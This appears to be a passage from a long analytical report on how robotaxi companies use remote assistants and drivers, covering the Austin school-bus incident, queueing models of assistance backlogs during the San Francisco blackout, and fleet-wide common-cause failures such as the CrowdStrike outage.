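The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research from 2019 suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Its criticism of Waymo for the longer delay to the Philippines is weaker, because Waymo's staff there only give advice, and an extra tenth of a second in each direction hardly matters in an exchange that lasts several seconds. The street can change a lot in those seconds wherever the assistant sits, so the vehicle has to check the scene again before it acts.

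Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars as a last resort. The car must be stationary when they take over, and its software limits them to 10 mph. Tesla has still reported three crashes with a remote driver in control, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In July 2025, a remote driver drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In both cases a safety monitor was behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May 2026, a remote driver trying to get a car out of a dead-end street in Houston drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

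Delay probably didn't cause the tree stump collision, since a car at that speed moves only about 30 centimetres in 300 milliseconds. A poor view of the ground is a more plausible cause. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is expected because those reports cover only crashes. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive remotely without incident, so nobody outside the company can calculate a collision rate.

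A good argument for allowing some remote driving is that it can clear a lane before anyone reaches the car. During the response to the Austin shooting, a police officer in contact with Waymo had to climb into the robotaxi and drive it to a parking garage, Axios reported. Waymo has a more limited tool for a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the car to move out of the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

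### How the companies describe their remote staff

| Company | What remote staff can do | Can they drive? | If the connection fails or nobody answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Answer questions, indicate lanes, propose paths | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Vehicle finds a place to pull over |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest paths | No | Vehicle can pull over by itself |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car forward or back, reboot systems | Yes, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
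| Aurora | Give information and advice | No | Truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Motional | Approve or suggest plans | No | Vehicle performs a minimal risk manoeuvre |

The table omits Baidu because Markey did not question the company. Waymo told Markey that some Chinese companies use remote driving, but Waymo is a competitor and did not name any of them, so its remark does not establish whether Baidu's staff drive cars remotely.

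Tesla and Waymo each present their remote support as safer. Tesla told California's regulator that its staff, who all work in the United States, know local road rules better and have better connections (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team*). It cited Waymo's trouble during the blackout as evidence. The comparison is hard to test because Tesla's service also relied on human drivers in the cars, and neither company publishes how often its remote staff step in.

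### A connection lost outside the design domain

The plans for a lost connection assume that the vehicle can still stop safely by itself. Brettin and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper on remote operation that it may be unable to do so where it most needs help.

The researchers give the example of a robotaxi that calls a person to guide it through a construction site. If the site is inside the vehicle's operational design domain, the automated driving system should be able to drive through without help. If the site is outside, the system may be unable to stop safely because it wasn't designed to operate there. Yet the system is the only backup if the connection to the person drops. The researchers note that some would call this a paradox.

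SAE J3016 does not settle what a vehicle should do if it loses its remote connection after leaving its operational design domain. Leaving the domain should trigger a fallback, but this vehicle had already left when the connection dropped. For a remote driver who loses the connection, J3016 refers to failure mitigation, such as stopping in the lane, but treats failure mitigation as outside its scope. A second radio link makes a lost connection less likely but cannot rule it out, because the vehicle's maker does not control the phone masts or how busy the network is.

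The researchers therefore propose a separate design domain for remote operation. A person may guide or drive the vehicle only in conditions where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. If the vehicle has a dedicated system for stopping, these conditions can extend beyond those in which the automated driving system can drive, because a system that only has to stop does not need to work out where a temporary lane leads.

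At the construction site, the rule would work as follows:

1. The robotaxi detects the site while it is still in *A*.
2. If the site is outside *M*, nobody may guide the robotaxi into it. The vehicle stops before the cones or takes another route.
3. If the site is within *M*, a person guides the vehicle through. If the connection drops, the stopping system looks for workers and barriers and brings the vehicle to a suitable stop. If it starts to rain and *M* excludes rain, the vehicle has to begin stopping while it still can.
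4. At the far end, the vehicle is back in *A* and the automated driving system takes over.

The vehicle's safety then no longer depends on a perfect connection. But the rule works only if the vehicle detects the boundaries of *A* and *M*, and the researchers acknowledge that it may miss them. They have also not built or tested the system. The stopping system would have to handle the conditions that designers excluded from *A* because they were too difficult, and the researchers say it would itself be a level 4 system. A company that hoped to use remote staff instead of solving the hard cases would still have to solve part of them. One of the four researchers works for Vay, a remote-driving company, although the proposal would restrict that business.

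The researchers would allow few exceptions. They suggest driving outside *M* might be justified in a natural disaster or to rescue someone in immediate danger, but say these uses need further study.

It is unclear how much this problem affects today's robotaxis. A vehicle that only needs to know which lane is closed may be well within the conditions it was designed for and able to stop without help. The risk is greater when a person proposes a path through a scene that the software cannot interpret. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles and taxis, told Markey that its staff can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Companies could resolve much of the uncertainty by cutting a vehicle's connection when it is halfway through a closed-off construction site and publishing what it did.

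### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped first. It sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

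This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo vehicle did, and nobody crashed. The account is preliminary, and as of March the NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

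Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The assistant was in Michigan, while Waymo's staff with foreign licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the vehicle moved off, so even video delayed by a fraction of a second would have shown them. The other cars driving past may have misled the assistant, but that is a guess.

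The office has a stronger point when it asks why the vehicle followed the advice. The vehicle's "final authority" protects well against a dangerous path but poorly against wrong information. The vehicle can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. Here it had asked about the signals because its software was uncertain about them, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

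The vehicle could still take its own evidence into account. If the software puts the probability of an active school bus at *p* and assistants answer wrongly with probability *e*, the probability after a "No" is

*pe* / [*pe* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)].

With *p* = 90% and *e* = 1%, there is still an 8% chance that children are boarding. A second "No" from another assistant would reduce it to about 0.1% if the two make mistakes independently. They might not if both are watching the same blurred video. Asking twice also uses more staff time, so a company might require it only when a wrong answer would be dangerous.

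The wording may also have contributed. The vehicle's prompt combined two questions, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle ahead was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions would at least have shown which part the assistant got wrong.

Austin's school district has reported several other Waymo vehicles passing stopped buses, including one two days later. Another passed a stopped bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The NTSB describes an assistant's part only in the 12 January case, so remote staff shouldn't be blamed for the whole series. In December, a month before the assistant's mistake, Waymo had notified regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

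### Starting cold and staying alert

A remote assistant first sees the scene when the request arrives and has to work out what is happening within seconds, whereas a driver approaching a stopped bus has usually watched it slow down. Rewinding the video helps but takes time. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a scene is confusing.

Assigning a person to watch each vehicle continuously would avoid the cold start, but watching a car that rarely needs help is monotonous, and attention drifts. Waymo and Tesla instead have their staff wait for requests, which can also be dull on a quiet night. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. The companies gave Markey no error rates, so it is unclear from their letters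 whether 12 hours is too long or whether the breaks work.

The companies also respond differently when an assistant makes a mistake. Waymo immediately withdraws the assistant's certification until the person has retrained. May Mobility recreates the event in a simulator and coaches the assistant. Aurora investigates how the error occurred and may change its tools or procedures, which seems the most useful response if a badly worded question contributed to the error.

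### When the vehicle rejects good advice

Motional's vehicles will not proceed if they detect an object in the planned path, whatever the human assistant suggests. This protects a cyclist the assistant has overlooked. But if the software has mistaken an empty bag for a solid object, the error that stopped the vehicle may also keep it from following the assistant's correct advice to proceed.

Smith calls this the "I'm sorry, Dave" question, after the computer that refuses an astronaut's order in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Shortly after the San Francisco blackout, he speculated that Waymo's vehicles might have rejected every option their assistants could recommend. Waymo's later account suggests a backlog of requests instead. Waymo does not publish how often its vehicles reject advice, so it is hard to judge how common the problem is.

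Making vehicles more willing to accept advice would help with the bag but would also make mistakes like the one in Austin more likely. It is better to consider how safely the vehicle can test the advice. A car can creep towards a supposed bag at walking pace and stop if it meets resistance, as long as there is no chance that the object is a person. It has no comparable way to test whether a bus is loading children. Tesla's "nudge" command, which moves the car a short distance at low speed, would suit the first case. Tesla's remote drivers can take control only if the automated driving system grants them access, and the software first checks the connection and the vehicle's condition. If the vehicle still will not move, the company has to send someone to it.

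## What happens when hundreds of machines ask for help at the same time?

How long a robotaxi waits for a remote assistant depends mostly on how many other vehicles are asking for help. An assistant who takes 30 seconds to answer a question is fast enough when one robotaxi needs help, but not when 199 others are ahead of it in line. The wait can jump from under a second to several minutes even if the assistants work as fast as usual.

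### Remote help as a queue

The load on a remote assistance centre depends on the arrival rate *λ* (requests per minute), the handling time *s* (the minutes an assistant spends on each request) and the number of assistants on duty, *N*. Utilisation, *λs*/*N*, is the share of the assistants' time that requests take up. Above 100%, a queue builds up. Below 100%, the assistants keep up on average, although requests that happen to arrive together may still have to wait.

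Call centres estimate these waits with the Erlang C formula. If *A* = *λs* and *X* = (*A*ᴺ/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*), the probability that a request has to wait is

*X* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *X*),

and the mean wait is that probability multiplied by *s*/(*N* − *A*).

In a hypothetical fleet of 800 vehicles, 20 assistants who each take 30 seconds per request can handle 40 requests a minute. If all the vehicles are moving and each asks for help every 30 minutes on average, about 27 requests arrive each minute and the assistants are busy 67% of the time. In that case, 6% of requests have to wait, and the mean wait across all requests is 0.3 seconds.

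Now suppose the traffic lights fail and each moving vehicle asks every 10 minutes. At first, 80 requests arrive each minute, twice what the assistants can handle. The queue does not grow forever, because a vehicle that is waiting for one answer does not ask anything else. If *L* vehicles are stuck, the others send 0.1 × (800 − *L*) requests a minute, so the queue stops growing when

0.1 × (800 − *L*) = 40,

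which gives *L* = 400. Half the fleet is then stuck. The assistants release 40 vehicles a minute, so each one is stuck for about 10 minutes.

The queue also forms quickly, with roughly 400 × (1 − e^(−*t*/10)) vehicles stuck after *t* minutes, or about 160 after five minutes and 250 after ten. If the vehicles then went back to requesting help every 30 minutes, the assistants would need about 20 minutes to clear a full backlog of 400.

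| Each moving vehicle asks every | Utilisation | Vehicles stuck | Time stuck per request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 13 | 30 seconds |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 16 | 32 seconds |
| 15 minutes | 100% | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 100% | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 100% | 600 | 15 minutes |

The tipping point for this fleet is one request per vehicle every 20 minutes. A company that tracked only its average waiting time would get little warning before reaching it, because that average is still about two seconds at 80% utilisation.

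### Stuck vehicles make more work

Erlang C applies only if requests arrive independently and at a steady average rate. When a power cut hits a whole district, many vehicles meet the same problem at once, and those that stop get in the way of the rest. Smith noticed in images of the San Francisco blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He also suggested that a poor system for managing requests could make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of assistants alone would cause.

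A small change to the invented fleet shows how this could happen. Suppose that every 100 stuck vehicles add 0.02 requests a minute to what each moving vehicle sends, because it keeps meeting blocked lanes. Even if the traffic lights are working again and vehicles would otherwise ask every 30 minutes, the balance becomes

(1/30 + 0.0002*L*) × (800 − *L*) = 40.

This equation has two solutions, *L* ≈ 133 and *L* = 500. The assistants gradually clear the queue if fewer than 133 vehicles are stuck, but above that number the queue grows to 500 and stays there even after the original cause has gone. If each vehicle requested help every 10 minutes, the number stuck would pass 133 in about three minutes.

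The strength of this feedback is a guess, because no company has published a measurement of it. Nobody outside the industry can tell whether a real fleet has a point past which it can't recover.

### How many assistants the published models call for

*Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) proposed a national support system modelled on air traffic control and gave an early, optimistic estimate of the staff it would need. It assumed that a tenth of American driving was driverless, that a vehicle needed help once every 11,000 miles, and that each case took 10 minutes. The San Francisco metropolitan area would then need 40 remote staff at peak times for somebody to be free to take all but one in 1,000 requests.

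They did consider clustered requests, such as when a fallen tree stops several vehicles in a row. They approximated the number of staff needed as *q* + *x*√*v*, where *q* is the average number of requests in progress, *v* is the variance of that number, and *x* is a safety margin. For independent requests, *v* equals *q*. When they quadrupled the variance, their estimate for San Francisco was 51 people.

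Eleven extra people would not help much in a blackout. Higher variance means bigger swings around the same average load, but a blackout raises the average for hours, and in the invented fleet it tripled the load.

The request rate is also doubtful because it comes from California's reports on test vehicles, which record how often automated driving was interrupted, not how often a car requested help. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week. At one request per 11,000 miles, the fleet would make about two requests an hour and its 70 or so assistants would have almost nothing to do, so real vehicles must request help far more often.

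*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) studies requests that arrive in large batches. In its design, a vehicle that expects trouble sends simulated versions of the next few seconds to many people at once, so a single request might occupy hundreds of them. The paper calculates that a fleet of 1,000 taxis would need no more than one person per vehicle, even with batches of around 500. Each of these batches comes from one vehicle, but the same mathematics applies when many vehicles ask for help at once. When requests are independent, the spare staff a centre needs grows only with the square root of the load, but when they arrive in large batches, staffing has to grow in proportion to the batch size. A company that doubles its fleet in a city therefore needs about twice as many reserve staff to handle a blackout there.

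Later work still commonly assumed that requests for help arrive independently of one another. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) used this assumption to find the smallest team that keeps the chance of everyone being busy below a chosen limit.

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates how long a team of remote operators sized for ordinary demand would take to respond to a citywide stop. Goodall assumes that all American driving is automated, vehicles need help once every 397 hours, and each request takes five minutes. Ordinary demand would then require 19,072 operators nationwide, and Boston's proportional share would be about 240. If an emergency order stopped every moving vehicle in Boston, 147,000 of them would need help at once. Even if all 240 operators were at work, they would need about two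 days to help each vehicle once.

Remote driving needs many more people than remote assistance, because the driver is occupied for as long as the vehicle moves. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), a simulation of remotely driven trucks, one driver for every two trucks kept the average wait below 20 minutes. A company that drove a stalled robotaxi fleet remotely would face a much longer queue than one that only answered questions.

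### What the companies have disclosed

Of the seven companies that replied to Senator Markey in 2026, only Waymo said how many assistants it had on duty. It had one for every 43 vehicles, which is close to the ratio in the hypothetical fleet. The request rate and handling time matter just as much, but Waymo withholds the request rate and says only that the handling time is short.

Each of Waymo's 70 or so assistants is also certified for only certain types of request. According to the company's letter to Markey, the total includes the Event Response Team, which handles collisions and talks to the police. That could be a problem in a surge. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the flood of requests during the blackout for slow answers both to its vehicles and on its hotline for first responders.

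Waymo forecasts its staffing needs by city, time of day and expected mileage. It told Markey that its vehicles were making fewer requests per mile and that it would adjust staffing accordingly. Staffing to the forecast is efficient on ordinary days but can make a blackout worse. Suppose the hypothetical vehicles improve until they request help only once an hour. Twelve assistants can then keep the mean wait at 0.3 seconds. If the traffic lights fail and each vehicle again requests help every 10 minutes, 560 vehicles get stuck for about 23 minutes each, compared with 400 for 10 minutes before the improvement. A fleet that rarely needs help can therefore be more vulnerable to a sudden problem that affects many vehicles at once, unless the company keeps more staff than average demand requires.

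Only Zoox's letter described reducing the number of vehicles to match the staff. The company monitors how busy its assistants are in real time and, if necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more assistants or transfers work to another centre. It did not disclose how busy assistants must be before it acts.

### The confirmation checks at dark signals

Waymo's vehicles could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a person that it was safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", and the checks had worked in smaller power cuts. By December 2025, the company had far more vehicles, and a single power cut could cause many of them to request confirmation at once.

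The checks make sense for an isolated dark signal. Suppose the software mistakes a lit signal for a dark one once in 10,000 times, and on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dark. Then half of the signals that look dark are actually lit, and a vehicle that drove on without asking might run a red light. But in a blackout that has darkened nine signals out of ten, only about one in 90,000 signals that look dark is lit. The checks are then almost useless, but hundreds of vehicles are requesting them at the same time.

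Dark signals alone may not explain the backlog, however. Waymo reported 7,000 crossings that Saturday, which is fewer than 11 a minute if they were spread evenly between noon and 11 pm. At that rate, five or six assistants could have handled one 30-second request per crossing. The requests must have been concentrated in a much shorter period, taken far longer than 30 seconds, or come with many others caused by the congestion. Waymo has not published the number of requests or how many assistants were working that evening.

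The rule for waiting made the queue more harmful. A Waymo vehicle that loses its connection should pull over. But according to Waymo's filing, if the connection works and every assistant is busy, the vehicle keeps waiting because nothing has technically failed.

Koopman told Fortune that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once. He argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the vehicles began having problems. Waymo's later account of the backlog supports most of this diagnosis, although the software also contributed by requesting help and then waiting indefinitely.

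Koopman's remedy of suspending rides would have had to come early. Waymo suspended rides 55 minutes after the surge began, but the hypothetical fleet would have had 380 vehicles stuck after half an hour. Suspending rides also leaves the cars on the street, and they still have to cross junctions with failed signals to reach a depot. It would have worked best in the early afternoon, when signals had already failed but the assistants were still keeping up. But Waymo would then have had to withdraw a service that appeared to be working, during a power cut when people needed transport.

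### Asking fewer questions

The most effective fix is to reduce the number of requests. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its vehicles context that an individual car lacks. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that vehicles at dark signals in these regions "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

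The risk is that the vehicles also stop asking for help when they need it. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions, and a car that treats every dark signal as a four-way stop could go against an officer's instructions. The map of the blackout also has to be updated as power returns street by street, and vehicles might not receive the updates if an earthquake had damaged the phone network too.

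Waymo has also added an internal alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This should shorten the 55-minute delay if someone has the authority to act on the alert immediately. But it would not detect a surge with another cause, such as the crowds and closed roads after the fireworks on 4 July. An alert based on queue length would detect both kinds of surge.

An assistant could also give one answer to many vehicles, such as 10 cars asking about the same junction. But a wrong answer would then send all 10 the wrong way.

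### A default when nobody answers

A vehicle could also stop waiting after a fixed time and act without help. Waymo's vehicles already resolve most of their requests before an assistant responds, so their own decisions are often good enough.

Suppose the hypothetical vehicles wait no more than two minutes for an assistant and then proceed if their software considers it safe. About 150 would be stuck at any time instead of 400, and about 25 a minute would proceed without an answer. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a stopped car does 7 points of harm a minute and a wrong decision does 1,000. Having 250 fewer cars stuck would prevent 1,750 points of harm a minute. If the software was wrong 1% of the time and an assistant 0.2%, letting cars proceed without an answer would add 200 points a minute. The two-minute limit would do more harm than it prevented if the software was wrong more than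 about 7% of the time.

This calculation suits a dark junction, where a careful car can creep forward and watch for traffic, but not a stopped school bus, where one wrong decision could kill a child. Vehicles therefore need different defaults for different questions. Pulling off the road, the default for Aurora's trucks, is safer than guessing but needs a free space. If 150 robotaxis all tried to pull over in the same few streets, many would not find one.

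### Reserve staff

Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, told Cyprus Mail that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have a backup for catastrophic failures. Cummings argued that remote staff are there for when the system does not respond as it should.

Reserve staff can work if they arrive quickly. If 20 more assistants joined the invented centre 10 minutes into the surge, about 250 vehicles would already be stuck, and the new assistants could help clear the backlog in roughly another 20 minutes. If they took an hour to arrive, nearly 400 vehicles would be stuck for most of that hour. Waymo says it can add assistants as demand grows, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company has improved its staffing for major incidents. Waymo has not published how many people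 it can add, or how fast, so outsiders cannot check whether the reserve would have been enough in December.

People who rarely do the job may also be slow at it. If average handling time in the invented fleet rose from 30 to 45 seconds, the original 20 assistants would leave 533 vehicles stuck instead of 400. Hampshire and colleagues thought that a shared national service would need fewer people than many separate ones. It could also lend staff to any city that had an emergency, but only if the companies agreed on common tools and training.

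Existing assistants could perhaps take on more than one vehicle at a time. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), which compared ways of guiding automated vehicles through roadworks, found that people could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. However, the participants were fresh and alert, unlike assistants several hours into a blackout.

### Who gets help first

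If the assistants cannot help everyone promptly, the order in which they answer matters. First come, first served may free the fourth car in a line while the first still blocks the road, even though it seems fair. A standard rule from queueing theory is to divide the harm that each answer would prevent per minute by the time the answer takes in minutes, and start with the highest result. A lone car that causes 7 points of harm a minute and has a 30-second question scores 14. A car holding up four other robotaxis causes 35 points of harm a minute, so even if its question takes 90 seconds, it scores about 23 and should go first.

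Under this rule, a car that blocks nobody could wait for hours, possibly with a passenger inside. The company can prevent this by raising a vehicle's priority as it waits. Somebody also has to keep track of the whole street. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) cites earlier arguments that one person cannot help a single vehicle and oversee a fleet at the same time, and it assigns the two jobs to different people.

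Software could do some of the ranking. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read a short description of a vehicle's surroundings and planned path, explain the situation to an assistant, and score its urgency from 0 to 10. The explanation is meant to save some of the time an assistant loses when switching between vehicles. Each message is about 40 kilobytes, roughly 600 times smaller than the raw camera images, which would help on a crowded phone network. The model took 4.4 seconds per vehicle on one processor, so a company would have to process many vehicles at once to avoid taking nearly an hour to get through 800.

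The greater difficulty is that the score measures only problems with the vehicle's own plan. A 10 means the plan has an immediate safety problem, and a 5 means it is safe but inefficient. A robotaxi waiting at a dark junction would probably score about 5, even with an ambulance stuck three cars behind it. To rank that vehicle correctly, the company would need to know about the ambulance, but in December the people who knew about such blockages were waiting on hold.

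## Why do many machines fail together, and how can one fault be kept from stopping a fleet?

Remote assistants can cope with vehicles that get into trouble one at a time, but they fall behind when hundreds need help at once. Many vehicles get into trouble together because they share something, such as a program, a server or a district without power. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has its analysts look for groups of components that resemble each other in task, manufacturer, maintenance or surroundings, because one cause could disable them all. The cars in a robotaxi fleet are alike in all four ways, so one fault could stop them all at once, whereas a city's human drivers don't all make the same mistake at the same time.

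### What the vehicles share

| Shared cause | How it reaches many vehicles | Known robotaxi case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same software | Every vehicle misjudges the same kind of situation | Waymo in freeway construction zones, 2026 (no mass stoppage) |
| Bad update or map | One defective file arrives everywhere within minutes or hours | None made public |
| Cloud service or mobile network | Vehicles lose routes, instructions or remote help together | Cruise, May and June 2022; possibly Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026 |
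| Expired certificate | Servers reject every vehicle from the same second | None made public |
| Outside event | Every vehicle in the area meets the same unfamiliar situation | Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 and July 2026 |

A flaw in shared software can affect a whole fleet without stopping any vehicles. Waymo's June 2026 recall over construction zones covered nearly its entire US fleet, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). Every recalled car had the same weakness, whether or not it had encountered a closed freeway lane.

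Companies also run routing, navigation and remote assistance on central servers, as Tech Brew points out, so one breakdown there can reach the whole fleet. The stoppage in Wuhan may be an example, since one suspected cause is a lost connection. According to an unconfirmed report, Baidu's engineers ordered the stop instead. If so, the shared cause was a central command that worked as intended.

Expired certificates are an easily overlooked cause of fleet-wide failure. A vehicle and a server use certificates, which are small files with expiry dates, to prove their identities to each other. If nobody renews the server's certificate, every vehicle loses its connection in the same second, although nothing has broken. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software cut off mobile data for tens of millions of people in Britain and Japan. A robotaxi fleet that relied on one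 of those networks would have lost its connection too.

Causes can also combine, as in the San Francisco blackout, when all the vehicles met dark signals, followed the same rule about asking for confirmation, and depended on the same remote assistants. An earthquake could also damage roads and knock out the phone network. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that a company that handles a blackout badly should have to prove that it can handle an earthquake.

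### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify failures with a shared cause. It divides each unit's failure rate *λ* into a fraction *β* from causes that affect every unit at once and a fraction 1 − *β* from faults in that unit alone.

If 1,000 vehicles drive around the clock and each stops for half an hour once per 1,000 hours, one vehicle stops every hour on average, and an average of 0.5 are stopped at any moment. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more are stopped at a given moment is about 1.7 in ten billion. The fleet would have ten stopped at once roughly every 35,000 years.

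If *β* is 1%, the shared cause occurs at a rate of *βλ* = 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 per hour, so it stops the whole fleet once every 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years. If *β* is 10%, it stops the fleet about once every 14 months.

| *β* | Single-vehicle stops per year | Whole fleet stops | Average blocked time per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8,760 | Never | 4,380 vehicle-hours |
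| 1% | 8,672 | Once in 11 years | 4,380 vehicle-hours |
| 10% | 7,884 | Once in 14 months | 4,380 vehicle-hours |

The last column does not change, because *β* affects only how the stops bunch together. A regulator that received only yearly totals could hardly tell these fleets apart. With *β* at 1%, ten years out of 11 would show about 4,340 vehicle-hours of blocking, and the year in which 1,000 cars froze at once would show about 4,840, a 12% increase that could be mistaken for the effect of a wet winter. The fleets do differ in the variance of the number of stopped vehicles, which rises from 0.5 to about 5.5, but nearly all of that increase comes from the one fleet-wide stop, so no one could measure it until the stop had happened.

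Small values of *β* also matter when engineers rely on backups. *Common Cause Failure*, a set of course notes, considers ten units that each have a 1% chance of failing. If the units fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If *β* is 1%, that chance is 10⁻⁴.

Making individual vehicles more reliable does not make a fleet-wide stop less likely. If engineers eliminated nine tenths of the independent failures in the example, total blocked time would fall by 89%, but the whole fleet would still stop once in 11 years.

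The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains that it assumes every unit fails whenever the common cause occurs. In Wuhan, only a tenth of the fleet may have stopped, and the model cannot represent such an event because it allows only for one vehicle failing or all of them. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two units failing, three units, and so on, but they need more data. No robotaxi company has published a value of *β*, and values from other industries describe parts such as pumps and valves. The figures of 11 years and 14 months therefore illustrate how the model works and should not be read as forecasts.

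### One defective file: the CrowdStrike outage

One defective file disrupted airlines around the world in July 2024, so The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) goes too far when it describes correlated failure as a risk with no analogue in conventional transport. No robotaxi company has documented a bad update in comparable detail, so the 2024 failure is the best case to learn from.

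CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon. On Windows computers, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Because new methods of attack keep appearing, the company regularly sends the program small data files that describe the behaviour it should look for.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of rule the company introduced in February 2024. The rule's definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches any value, so the program never tried to read a 21st value. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a 21st value from the list of 20, reached memory it could not read, and crashed Windows.

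Several checks could have caught the mismatch:

- The tools that built the program did not compare the two numbers.
- All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field.
- The validator, which checks each data file before release, also assumed that the program would supply 21 values.
- The program did not check the length of the list before reading from it.
- The company did not release the data file in stages.

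CrowdStrike did release new versions of the program itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of these safeguards applied to the July file because it contained configuration data, which the company handled separately from code.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). By then the file had reached about 8.5 million computers, a Microsoft figure given in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. These were less than 1% of Windows machines, but many belonged to hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not repair computers that had already crashed, so customers and CrowdStrike staff at first had to fix them by hand. It took ten days to get about 99% of the affected program's installations back online.

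CrowdStrike now checks that the numbers of fields match when it builds the program, tests every field with specific values, and checks the length of the list while the program runs. It also releases data files to larger and larger groups of computers, waiting after each release, and gives customers more control over when they receive the files.

A robotaxi company sends its cars data, including maps, road closures and areas without power. If a new map crashes the cars' software, withdrawing the map will not move the stopped cars out of the road.

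### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged rollout, a few machines receive an update first, and the rest receive it only if those keep working properly. This would almost certainly have limited the damage from the faulty CrowdStrike file, because affected computers crashed soon after they received it. How well a staged rollout protects a fleet depends on how often the defect appears.

Suppose an update makes the vehicles in the earlier example stop ten times as often, once per 100 hours. Ten test vehicles driving for a day cover 240 hours and should stop 2.4 times on average, but there is a 9% chance that none of them stops. Fifty vehicles should stop 12 times on average, and the chance that none of them stops is about six in a million.

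Rarer defects take much longer to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a defect, the test group has to drive about three times the average interval between occurrences. If the defect appears once per 100,000 hours, 50 vehicles need 250 days. If it appears only in a blackout, the test group may never encounter it. Similarly, the mismatch at CrowdStrike went undetected through four earlier releases of data because none of them used the 21st field.

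A company can't wait 250 days for every update. Erdogan, Strandberg and colleagues (2024) argue that automated driving systems need frequent updates while they are on the road. But RISE's *SALIENCE4CAV*, a summary of a Swedish research project, notes that the safety argument has to be complete and consistent for each update. Judging whether the first vehicles to get an update are working properly is also harder than checking whether a computer has crashed. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls the assessment of these systems in use "conceptual, not yet operational".

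If the test group reveals a problem, the company needs to be able to return to the previous version. Sivencrona (2025), in *Continuously delivering safety cases*, calls for updates that are atomic and reversible and cannot disable the vehicle. An atomic update installs completely or not at all, so a lost connection cannot leave a car with half of each version. One way to meet these requirements is to keep the old version in separate storage and have a small, rarely changed program switch back to it if the new one fails to start. Rolling back is also risky, because it may restore the defect that the update was supposed to fix.

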